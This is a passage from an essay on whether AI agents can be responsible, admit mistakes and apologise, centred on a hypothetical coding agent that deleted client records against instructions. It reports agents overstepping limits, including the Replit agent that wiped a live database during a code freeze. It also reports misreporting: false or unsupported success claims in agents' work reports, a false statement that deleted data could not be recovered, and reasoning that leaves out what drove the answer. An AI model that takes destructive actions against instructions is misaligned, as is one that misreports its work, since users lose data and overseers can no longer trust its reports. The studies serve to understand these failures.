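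This answer seems weaker than the rest of Semler's case. Everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz already allows that people can extrapolate from one kind of suffering to another. The examples show that the experiences need not match, but not that an agent could extrapolate without ever having felt anything. Semler's better point, which she takes from the philosopher Lidal Dror, is that whether and how badly someone was hurt usually matters more than exactly what the hurt feels like. If an agent without sentience can know anything, it could know that someone was hurt and how badly.

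If an agent has no feelings, Semler says, something else, perhaps a goal, would have to motivate it to care. Semler points out that people often do the right thing from habit, or because it is right, without any warm feeling prompting them. A follower of Hume would say that a feeling must have played a part at some point, perhaps years earlier when the habit formed. The dispute has lasted partly because neither side has an uncontroversial example of an agent that cared without ever having felt anything.

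Semler's conclusion doesn't support blaming today's assistants. Elsewhere in the thesis, she argues that existing AI systems lack mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and that they have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. She claims that if an AI system is exempt from responsibility, the reason is not that it lacks feelings.

### Psychopaths

Psychopaths should help settle the question, because they seem to lack some of the relevant feelings. They can often recognise other people's emotions and talk fluently about right and wrong, but they show little remorse or sympathy. Watson and Shoemaker both exempt them from accountability, Watson because they cannot take part in the exchange of moral demands and Shoemaker because they lack empathy. According to Véliz, Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they don't appreciate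 moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't to blame for being that way.

Matthew Talbert, an attributionist, disagrees. A psychopath knows that his victim will suffer and doesn't want to suffer, but he decides that this is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this judgement expresses contempt for the victim, who can properly resent it. On this view, a responsible agent has to recognise that it is hurting someone and judge whether that counts, but it doesn't need empathy or guilt.

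Shoemaker objects to views of this sort. He imagines aliens who share most of our morality but also think it wrong to walk on grass, because of what it does to the grass. We can repeat what they tell us, but we can't see the bending of a blade of grass as a reason to do anything. If we keep crossing the lawn, it seems more natural to say that we are missing something, if there is anything to miss, than that we show contempt for the grass. It also seems that the aliens should make allowances for us. The psychopath may be in the same position toward people. Talbert could reply that we would be showing that we think the grass doesn't matter, and that if the aliens are right, they can object to that. Also, unlike grass, a human victim can explain what is being done to her to someone who has himself been hurt and frightened.

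Even if Talbert is right about psychopaths, it doesn't follow that the coding agent is blameworthy. A psychopath clearly has aims and judgements of his own, and plenty of feelings about what happens to him. Asking whether the coding agent made any judgement about the bakery's interests, dismissive or otherwise, raises the question about agency again.

If Levy is right, it doesn't follow that the coding agent is exempt because it can't feel, either. Semler notes that psychopaths also have problems with rational self-governance, so their failures might not come from a lack of empathy. Véliz cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and takes this to suggest that a weaker capacity for pain might weaken concern for others. But a correlation among people who can all feel pain to some degree is weak evidence about a system that can't feel it at all.

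The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something of it with them. On the account that Semler discusses, psychopaths have cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse, though these generalisations will not fit every individual. Since autistic people are plainly moral agents, Aaltola concludes that affective empathy is the kind that matters for moral agency. This at least suggests that skill at reading emotions, which AI assistants may well have, is a poor guide to whether it is appropriate to blame someone.

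### Companies

People resent tobacco companies themselves, as well as their executives, for having lied about cigarettes. But a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff. If this resentment makes sense, then either step 3 is false or companies can meet its requirement without feeling anything.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies can meet this requirement. As Semler describes their view, a company can have everything we want from guilt. It can come to believe that it was responsible, direct its attention and anger at its own failures, become more submissive towards those it harmed, compensate them, and change both its conduct and whatever led to it. We could design a coding agent and the procedures around it to do much the same.

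Semler agrees that this may be enough for the company to be responsible, but distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible. After an oil spill, a company can pay, accept sanctions and review its safety procedures, but people may still feel that something is missing, because they want someone to feel terrible. The same would be true of an artificial moral agent. She thinks it could be fully responsible for a wrong, but that there would be little point in wanting it to suffer. She concludes that we should prefer humans in roles where such feelings matter, such as juror or military commander.

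List conceded that companies may respond to reasons only through their members, and someone who accepts step 3 can say the same about guilt. When a victim's mother speaks at a shareholders' meeting, people in the room can feel ashamed, and the company's response may depend on their shame. The firm's employees might feel bad about the bakery, but then it is the firm that is ashamed, and the agent only caused the trouble. So blame for companies shows that a responsible party needn't have feelings of its own, but not that feelings could be absent altogether.

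### Would it be enough to act guilty?

On Pamela Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, someone is exempt from being held responsible if they lack the capacities that are ordinary among the people we deal with. Those people feel resentment and remorse as well as showing them in their behavior, and on many accounts the feeling is part of what makes the attitude what it is. If so, a program that perfectly imitates remorse without feeling it is still exempt, however many such programs there are, just as a baby boom would not make toddlers responsible. An artificial system that had these emotions would not be exempt merely for being artificial.

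One way to resist this is to deny that emotions must be felt. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they have no capacity for feelings. He argues that this quick argument needs critical examination, but doesn't claim to have proved that machines can have emotions. Some philosophers, for instance, think that anger is essentially a judgement that someone has wronged you. On that theory, a system that could make such judgements and changed its conduct accordingly might be angry or guilty without feeling so. Many people will object that this leaves out the feeling, which is the part they care about.

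Another approach is to ask what makes something a fitting object of our attitudes, regardless of what it feels. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might be appropriate objects of attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, even if they are not conscious. Tollon, by contrast, thinks the objective attitude is the right one to take to AI systems. Even if AI systems are fitting objects of love, that is weak evidence that they are fitting objects of blame, since parents love newborn babies but don't resent them.

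Researchers can simulate the effects of guilt without claiming that the agents feel anything. In July 2025, Theodor Cimpeanu, Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han published such a simulation in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. Their agents were very simple programs, not language models, that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some agents were prone to guilt, so after defecting they gave up some of their points and could switch to cooperating. "Non-social" guilt depended only on what the agent had done. "Social" guilt also depended on the other player's state, which took points to find out. Over time, strategies that earned more points spread through the population.

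Whether guilt lasted depended on how much it reduced an agent's payoff and on which agents played each other. When any agent could meet any other, guilt-prone strategies did well only if the reduction fell within a fairly narrow range. They prevailed over a wider range, and there was more cooperation overall, when agents played mainly with their neighbours in a network. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters there, which gave them some protection from exploiters.

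This helps explain why a tendency to penalise oneself and reform could survive among agents that compete for points. It is not evidence that any of the agents felt guilty, because "guilt" here is a rule for deducting points, and the results would have been the same under any other name. The agents also had no grasp of having wronged anyone, since the rules of the game defined what counted as an offence. They had at most a rudimentary form of one of the four capacities, being moved to act differently.

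The simulation does draw attention to the sacrifice guilt can involve, which is easy to overlook in arguments about feelings. If an agent gives something up when it feels guilty, others have some reason to expect better of it next time. The coding agent gave up nothing by saying "I'm sorry." The firm could add a penalty, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete files whenever it reports a serious error, but whether that would be a loss to the agent or only a restriction on it depends on whether anything matters to it.

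The bakery's owner would also find it hard to tell whether the agent felt anything. Scientists who study octopuses, whose minds are very unlike ours, try to credit them with a human-like capacity only when nothing simpler explains their behavior. By that standard, an assistant's expressions of guilt are very weak evidence of feeling, because they can always be explained more simply by training that taught it to sound contrite. Its later conduct is better evidence, though of a different capacity. If the agent starts asking before it deletes clients' files, and keeps doing so without further complaints, the owner has some reason to think that it responded to her complaint, but still almost none to think that it felt bad.

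## What would an AI system have to do to admit a mistake?

People admit mistakes so that others can correct them, work out who should answer for them, and decide how far to trust the person next time. Just saying "I'm sorry, that was my mistake" does little of this. To admit a mistake fully, the coding agent would have to detect the error, report it unprompted, say whose error it was, explain the true cause, repair the harm, and not repeat it. None of these steps obviously requires feeling, but most depend on how the developer and the firm have set up the agent.

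### From detecting an error to not repeating it

To detect an error, the agent needs something to compare its work with. It could list the folders before and after the clean-up and check each missing one against the instruction to leave client records alone. Having the model reread its own answer is a weaker check, because the same model may well repeat a false assumption, such as that the bakery's folder was test data. A client list, a test result or an error message is more likely to expose the mistake.

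To report the error unprompted, the agent needs a way to reach someone who can act, and a tendency to use it. Training can weaken that tendency. If the people or programs that rate the agent's work see only summaries, and favor those that sound successful, it may learn to leave failures out. Late reports are also less credible. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts*, the philosopher Nick Smith (2017) advises officials to give offenders more credit for volunteering incriminating evidence, especially if it would have been hard to find. He also advises them to doubt anyone who claims to have disclosed everything and then reveals more under pressure.

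To say whose error it was, an AI system needs a record of who gave which instruction and who did what. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) uses a standard classification of how people account for conduct that others object to. Someone who apologises accepts that they did it, that it was wrong and that they are responsible. The alternatives are to offer an excuse, to deny that the act was wrong (a justification) or to deny having done it. If somebody had mislabelled the folder, the agent would have an excuse, and "that was my mistake" would be at least partly false. The agent can read its instructions and its log of commands, but it probably can't find out who neglected the backup, so it should leave that open instead of taking all the blame.

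The true cause is harder to establish. A model writes an explanation of its own behaviour the same way it writes anything else, and the explanation may not describe what led to the act. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot why it couldn't link to its sources. The chatbot mentioned copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew those reasons, apologised, and said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give links. The new explanation sounds more candid, but the user couldn't tell whether it was true. The firm, by contrast, can check the coding agent's explanation against the logs. If the agent blames the folder's name, the firm can also rerun the job on dummy folders with other names.

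Repairing a mistake takes tools, permissions and sometimes restraint. Deleted files often stay on a disk until new data overwrites them, so the agent may help most by stopping work and telling the employee not to save anything to that disk. It might then rebuild some of the accounts from invoices and emails, if the firm lets it read them. If the records can't be recovered, the bakery may want compensation, which the agent has no money to pay.

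To avoid repeating the error, an AI system needs a change that outlasts the conversation. A product with memory can store a note about the deletion, which helps if the system retrieves it when it is relevant to a later job and the model follows it. The developer can retrain the model on similar cases, which could also protect its other customers, but retraining is slow and may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. The firm can add a standing instruction to ask before deleting anything. This takes effect at once, but the agent has already overridden one instruction and could override another. The agent controls none of these changes, except perhaps writing the note, so if it writes "this won't happen again", it is mostly predicting what other people will do.

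### Admitting fallibility without giving in

When a user objects to an answer, the assistant doesn't yet know whether it has a mistake to admit. The following illustration, with invented figures, shows how much an objection should count for. An assistant is right 80% of the time. Users object to 30% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. So out of every 100 answers, they object to 24 that are right and 18 that are wrong. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is:

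0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) ≈ 57%

The objection is evidence of a mistake, since it lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to about 57%. But the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, and an assistant that gave in every time would abandon a right answer in 24 of the 42 cases. It should lower its confidence and recheck, preferably in a way that doesn't just repeat its original reasoning. The absence of an objection is also evidence, since 56 of the 58 answers that nobody objects to are right, or about 97%.

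The strength of an objection as evidence depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. In the illustration, they object to wrong answers three times as often. The assistant starts with odds of four to one that its answer is right, so the ratio would have to exceed four for one objection to make the answer more likely wrong than right. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection is no evidence, and the probability that the answer is right stays at 80%. The same user repeating the objection more loudly adds little evidence, but if a second user, judging independently, also objects, the probability falls to about 31%.

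A real assistant won't know these rates, although its developer could estimate them by checking a sample of answers. The content of the objection also matters, since "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence than "the invoice shows £412". In the bookkeeping case, the agent hardly needs to estimate anything because it can look for the folder.

An assistant can therefore admit that it is fallible without conceding that any particular answer is wrong. A standing notice that it makes mistakes acknowledges the 20% but doesn't identify any of them. Conceding after every objection doesn't identify them either, since the user would get the same concession for a right answer. Magnell and Dahl (2026) suggest in *Epistemic apologies* that an apology for violating a norm governing belief and knowledge gives the parties a basis for repairing trust. A user who received a wrong answer could use that basis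 to decide which answers to rely on in future. An assistant would come closer to providing it if it conceded only when a recheck turned up an error.

### Twelve features of a full apology

An apology for an error includes an admission, but it also addresses the person wronged. In an overview of his work on apologies in law, Nick Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his account the strictest of its kind. It has twelve features, which fall into four rough groups:

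- Facts and blame: the offender gives a detailed account of what happened that the victim can agree with, accepts blame for it, has the standing to do so because the wrong was her own, and names each harm separately.
- Values: she identifies the moral principle behind each harm, commits herself to it, treats the victim as someone who can argue with her about right and wrong, and wishes she could undo what she did.
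- Delivery and follow-through: she apologises to the victim, not only to a third party, and then reforms and makes redress.
- State of mind: she apologises for the victim's sake and to affirm the value she breached, and she feels sorrow, guilt and sympathy.

The agent's apology is strongest in accepting blame. "That was my mistake" is close to "I was wrong", which Smith prefers to "I'm sorry" because people also say they are sorry about things they had no part in. But the agent refers to what happened only as "that", without mentioning the folder, the command or the instruction it overrode. It doesn't distinguish the harm to the bakery, which has lost three years of records, from the harm to the firm, which may lose a client. It also doesn't name the principle it violated or offer redress. The bakery's owner won't see the message unless someone forwards it.

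Better wording would fix much of this. If the employee asked for a fuller apology, a current assistant could easily set out the facts, list the harms, name the principle and address the letter to the bakery. The firm could add redress and reform. The rest depends on what the agent is, and wording can't supply it. Standing is the most awkward case. Under the encyclopedia's definition, only those who caused the offence can apologise, and the agent did cause the deletion. Smith also requires that the offender be able to accept the blame and that she make the apology herself. A lawyer, for example, can't feel guilt or do community service on her client's behalf. So if the agent is exempt from blame, it lacks the standing to apologise categorically. In that case, the firm can apologise for its own part, but there is no guilty agent on whose behalf it could apologise.

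Smith thinks an apology can still be worth something if it lacks some of the twelve features. He worries more about people reading too much into one. He criticises experiments on legal settlements in which a driver gave a "full" apology by saying that the accident was their fault, that they had been going too fast, and that they were very sorry. He points out that someone could say all this and do the same thing the next day. Likewise, a coding agent could write the bakery a much better apology and then delete another client's records in its next job.

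### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Because Smith's features are only an ideal, an assistant might lack several of them and still apologise. Magnus and colleagues argue that it can't, except in the thinnest sense. They start from the recorded message that tells callers on hold that the bank apologises for the delay. This is a rote apology, a general-purpose one, and the bank might as well play music. A chatbot's apology is longer and fits the occasion better, but they think it is a rote apology at most. They give three main reasons:

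1. Apologising is a performative act. Someone who says "I apologise" in the right circumstances thereby does something, as an umpire does when making a call. So even a chatbot that could state facts might lack the agency and social standing to apologise.
2. An apology needs first-person attitudes. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that he is angry, not that you are. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of the word, and echoing other people's sentences doesn't give it beliefs about itself.
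3. An apology repairs a relationship between moral agents who recognise each other as such. The one apologising must be able to change on purpose, make plans and keep up a relationship. In their view, chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, and many keep nothing from one conversation to the next.

Magnus and colleagues also consider whether a chatbot's apology could be useful as make-believe. Fintan Mallory has argued that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in a kind of pretence. Some pretence is valuable only for what it lets us imagine. A child who pretends that a couch is a fire engine could just as well use a bathtub. But if a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you are both using an imaginary hunter to find real stars. A chatbot's statements can be useful in the second way. If you pretend that it is asserting that a museum closes at five, and it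 is reliable, you learn when the museum closes. Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but they say it doesn't work for apologies, because if you pretend that the chatbot is sorry, you learn only what to imagine about the chatbot.

This seems right about an assistant that apologises to anyone who complains. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that it applies less well to one that apologises more profusely for worse errors and refuses to apologise when it has made none, because users could learn something from its apologies. But they would learn this from the admission inside the apology, which is a statement about what happened, and make-believe already covers statements. So an assistant might become good at admitting mistakes even if it can never apologise for them.

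The argument also relies on the claim that chatbots lack beliefs, which others dispute. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne wrote in 2024 that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues are doubtful, but reply that even if chatbots had beliefs about the world, it is hard to see how they could have genuinely first-person ones. This reply seems too quick. Children also learn the word "I" from other people. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realises that he is that person and stops to deal with the bag. His new belief is first-personal because it bears directly on what he does. If a coding agent read in a log that some process was deleting client files, worked out that it was that process,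 and stopped, it would have a state that functioned in the same way. Keshet would no doubt answer that the state meant nothing to the agent. Even if it did, the agent would only have recognised its own act, and might not regret it.

Apologies by companies are a good test of the other two reasons. Kureha recalls that Microsoft apologised when its chatbot Tay produced hate speech in 2016. A company may lack feelings, but it has plans, money, a future and people with the authority to speak for it. Its apology can therefore make it accountable to the person addressed for its future conduct, which *What Goes On When We Apologize?* identifies as one characteristic effect of an apology. According to Smith, Southwest Airlines employed a full-time apology officer who sent dissatisfied customers about 20,000 letters a year. Many were presumably close to rote, but all included his direct phone number,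 so a customer could take the matter further.

The comparison suggests that an apologiser needs the authority to make commitments and the means to keep them, and that a lack of feeling may not be what disqualifies a chatbot. Memory would supply part of the means. Magnus and colleagues accept that better chatbots have it, but add that improved performance after an apology wouldn't show a change of heart. The firm could also authorise its agent to apologise to the bakery in the firm's name. This apology could be genuine, but it would be the firm's, so "our mistake" would be more accurate than "my mistake".

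### Should developers make machines apologise?

Kureha asks whether it is morally permissible to make robots apologise, and his reasoning applies to assistants too. He begins with the argument against it that apologising means accepting responsibility, which current robots can't bear. But studies find that people hold robots responsible to some extent, and an apt apology probably encourages this. People then put less blame on the developers and operators, who may lose a reason to improve the machine. Kureha cites the worry that if a medical robot hurts a child, apologises and promises to do better, the child may trust it even though nobody has fixed anything. He thinks automatically reporting errors to the developer wouldn't be enough, because the listener can't tell whether anyone acts on the reports.

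An empty apology may also lead people to drop a complaint. Smith cites a 2009 study in which 45% of customers who received an electronic apology withdrew their complaints, compared with 23% of those offered cash. If the bakery's owner reacted the same way to the agent's message, she might never ask the firm why it had no backup.

One reply is that users know the apology is a fiction, just as film audiences know that the monster isn't real. Kureha answers that people readily deny that robots have experiences but less readily deny that they have agency. So someone may be sure that a robot feels nothing and still think it partly to blame. Fiction can also affect how people behave. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) also considers what happens when people engage with fictional worlds, and still holds AI companies responsible when chatbot use leads to harm.

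Kureha nevertheless rejects a general ban on robot apologies, because misplaced responsibility doesn't always matter much. Erica, an android from Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory in Japan, says "I'm sorry" when its speech recognition fails. The user only has to repeat a sentence, and nobody behind the robot has done anything seriously wrong. He also notes that people often apologise for things that aren't their responsibility. The ski jumper Sara Takanashi apologised after officials disqualified her at the Beijing Olympics over her suit, and some businesses hire out agents to apologise for their clients. He would judge each case by how serious the wrongdoing behind the failure is and how much users are likely to blame the robot. Microsoft, for example, was right to apologise for Tay rather than have Tay apologise.

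The point about minor lapses is convincing, but the appeal to human practice is less so. Takanashi's apology, even if unnecessary, didn't hide anyone's fault, whereas a hired apologiser's may well do so. The service isn't harmless just because people pay for it. Kureha himself says engineers should question bad habits of apology instead of copying them, and proposes building a robot that never apologises. He also assumes that robots like Erica have too little autonomy to create a responsibility gap, which is harder to assume about a coding agent that chooses and runs its own commands.

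The deleted records are much closer to Tay than to a misheard sentence, so by Kureha's test the agent should probably not be the one to apologise. It could still be the first to report the loss, perhaps by writing to the employee: "At 14:10 I deleted the bakery's folder, although you had told me to leave client records alone. I can't find a backup. I've stopped the job, and nobody should save anything to this disk until someone has tried to recover the files." This message would be more useful to the bakery than the one the agent sent, and it would leave the apology to the firm.

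## Do current assistants admit their mistakes?

Current assistants apologise a lot, but often for correct answers that they then repeat. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* by putting 210 questions to 14 models and challenging every answer. The questions covered seven subjects, including health, law and history, and were split equally between facts, explanations and advice. The scripted challenges disputed the claim itself ("That's completely false") or attacked the evidence for it, the model's competence or its right to give advice, each in mild, medium and strong wording. Another language model then labelled the 32,340 replies from the resulting 2,310 scenarios.

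The models validated the user, for example by apologising or agreeing, in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in only 2%. But they kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. About 33% of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim, so roughly 19% of all replies contained an apology but kept the original claim.

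Models were slightly more likely to soften or drop a claim when they apologised, since they kept it in 68% of the replies without an apology. But most replies had no apology. By calculation, about 21% of all replies changed the claim without an apology and about 14% changed it with one, so a user who relied on an apology as a sign that the answer had changed would miss most of the changes.

Two other language models rated about 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions as correct, so there were few errors to apologise for. But when a user doubted one model's correct statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the model replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." Because the reply apologises for the answer and then repeats it, the user is left unsure what to believe.

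Models also apologised more often when the user's tone was stronger. They apologised after 22.5% of mild challenges, 33.1% of medium ones and 42.4% of strong ones, although the three wordings made the same criticism. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that the apologies mainly serve to smooth over the disagreement.

When the question asked for advice, models also retreated by referring the user to an outside authority. They did this in 28% of these replies overall, and in 57% when the advice was about health. One model had suggested common painkillers to someone with frequent migraines. When challenged, it apologised and said it was not authorised to give medical advice. The model thus withdrew its suggestion without saying whether anything was wrong with it.

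The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. When Grok 4.1 apologised, it kept its claim more than 85% of the time, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 conceded something more than half the time. The more capable models were not consistently firmer, which suggests the differences come from how each developer trains them.

The study can't show how often assistants admit real errors, because the script challenged answers regardless of what they said. The labels are also less reliable for claims than for apologies. The labelling model agreed with a human annotator about 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology, but only 71% of the time on what had happened to the claim. Two human annotators agreed no more often on that question, largely because a softened claim is hard to tell from a kept one. Nobody scored the explanations and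 advice for correctness. Several developers have since released newer models.

### Do objections lead to corrections?

Early research simply measured how often assistants change their answers when challenged. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that models reversed about 46% of their answers after challenges such as "are you sure?", and that their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues reported in 2025 that models are overconfident in their first answer but overreact to criticism of it. A model that could see its earlier answer was less likely to change it than one that couldn't, but it still gave contrary advice more weight than the evidence warranted.

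In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tried two challenges on four models from 2025, using 200 maths and reasoning questions with known answers. The table shows how many right answers each model lost after a challenge and how many wrong ones it corrected.

| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 lost, 7 corrected | 14 lost, 11 corrected |
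| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 lost, 6 corrected | 30 lost, 11 corrected |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 lost, 10 corrected | 93 lost, 11 corrected |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 lost, 12 corrected | 14 lost, 18 corrected |

When told it was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. GPT-5.2 did worst with the gentler challenge, perhaps because it took the question as a hint. Saadat and Nemzer work for TELUS Digital, a company that sells AI services, though they scored the answers by hand against a published key. They never asked the models to answer again without a challenge, which is a bigger problem because a model that is half guessing at a hard problem may answer differently the second time anyway. This might help explain why GPT-5.2 lost over half its right answers here but hardly ever dropped a claim in the study by Alnasser and colleagues, where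 the factual questions were much easier.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of pushback from the effect of asking again. They showed a model a question and its own first answer, added one line of pushback, and asked it to answer again. They then repeated this without the pushback and counted only the difference. Most of their questions asked whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly, and they didn't assume that either verdict was right.

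Some of the newest models rarely changed their verdicts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 2 of 24,000 replays, and Claude Opus 5 was about as firm. But Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often when a user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict. In one story, the narrator pours water on a man's open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 had called this acceptable in all 21 trial answers, but it switched to "wrong" after a user made one such claim. Across ten of the models, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's trial answers were split.

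A model that changes its verdict on one of these stories could be correcting a mistake or giving in to pushback. To distinguish these, Huang and Zhang gave six of the models a long arithmetic task with a known answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the sum when challenged. The share of its replies that showed fresh calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% after four of the six polite challenges, and most of the recalculated answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When a user disagreed and it showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it was more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. In one case, it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong answer.

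Both models would score badly on a count of changed answers, though only one of them was giving in to pressure. Sonnet 4.6 could also tell correct working from incorrect working to some extent. When the researchers planted a worked solution containing a mistake, the model reached the right answer in 57% of replies to one kind of challenge and 38% of replies to another. It abandoned a correct solution in only 6% and 4% of replies, respectively. Huang and Zhang tested Astra only on the moral stories, so its firmness there doesn't show whether it would correct a real mistake.

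Objections that contain no new information rarely help weaker models. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up right answers about 42% of the time under pushback but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% to 14% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) also reports that such objections lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix incorrect ones. A user who suspects an error will probably do better to say what seems wrong than to ask whether the assistant is sure.

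### Errors that nobody has pointed out

In the bookkeeping case, the agent would ideally have reported the deletion before anyone complained. To do that, it would have had to notice the error, and agents do routinely look for errors. According to *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work by typing commands checked their work more than 99% of the time. Their final solutions were correct about 25 percentage points more often than their first complete attempts. But many errors remained after the checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the ones they detected.

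Agents seem worse at noticing errors from earlier in a project. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages. After a stage failed hidden tests, the agents failed to notice the error 94.9% of the time. Their own tests also missed many errors, since only 52.7% of the stages that passed those tests also passed the hidden ones.

In 367 cases, an agent finished a stage with its own tests still failing. In 321 of them, it said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. This excuse was probably good in some cases, because 45% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. But the other 55% failed them, so it was probably not always good.

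Even an agent that knows about a failure may not report it properly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had given to real users with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the number of reports containing a falsehood may be lower.

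Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. About 69% of the claims they classified overstated the agent's success. In one case, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent changed the code and assured the user that the tables would now exist. It re-examined its code only after the same errors came back following a restart, and found that it had been throwing away every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to clear up a case like this. The researchers selected cases that ended in an admission, so their collection doesn't show how often a challenge produces one.

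How honestly an agent reports a failure depends a lot on the prompt. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because an attachment was missing. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed a success they had no evidence for in 22.8% of replies. Adding an instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%. When the models had to fill in a form with the task's status, the evidence, any limitation and the next step, the rate fell to 0.8%.

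These false claims occurred mostly when the prompt encouraged them. In the first three models tested, they appeared in 85% of replies to prompts that forced a choice between answers, and they were also common when the prompt pushed the model to conceal the failure. With neutral prompts, their rate was close to zero. The firm could therefore improve its agent's reports with little effort by requiring a form like this. All the tasks involved a failure, though, so the experiment didn't test whether the form would make agents too reluctant to report real successes.

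Reports are also much more accurate when a computer can check the result exactly. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. Of 2,969 final reports of success or failure, 2,959 matched an independent check, and the other ten falsely claimed success. Ordinary office work can seldom be checked this strictly.

### Can a model know why it went wrong?

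An agent can read its log to find out what it did, but the log may not show why. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the process estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently picked up that explanation from its training text, but had learned to add differently.

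Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. Another Anthropic team tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Later models may do better, but a plausible chain of reasoning is not enough to show what caused an error.

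Lindsey's 2025 work on introspection is the most direct test of a model's self-knowledge. He found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to the model during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. If the model names the concept straight away, it can't have worked it out by rereading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, calls the ability limited and highly unreliable, but also cites evidence that models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that tendency when asked.

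So models seem to have some access to their own workings, but to a user, an explanation based on this access reads just like one the model has made up. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour and give whatever explanation seems plausible. It would be unfair to demand perfect self-knowledge of an AI system when we don't demand it of each other. But a person's colleagues can learn over the years when to discount what he says about himself.

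Fenoglio thinks that even perfectly accurate self-reports wouldn't make a model accountable. In his view, a report is a commitment only if whoever makes it belongs to a practice in which others can challenge them and impose consequences, and no test of a model's abilities could show that the model belongs to one. If he is right, the coding agent's "my mistake" is not an admission in the full sense, though the firm would still want it to be accurate.

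### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a real agent did much the same thing as the coding agent in the bakery example. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. By his account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

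When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted it had deleted the data without permission and against his instructions. It said it had "panicked" when it saw what looked like an empty database, and it called the result a catastrophic failure. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he tried the rollback and it worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded publicly within days. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and said this was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Replit began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may be why it was wrong about the rollback. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

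The agent therefore accurately admitted what it had done and which instruction it had overridden. But it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which was what Lemkin most needed to know at that point. If he had believed it, he might have given up on recovering the data.

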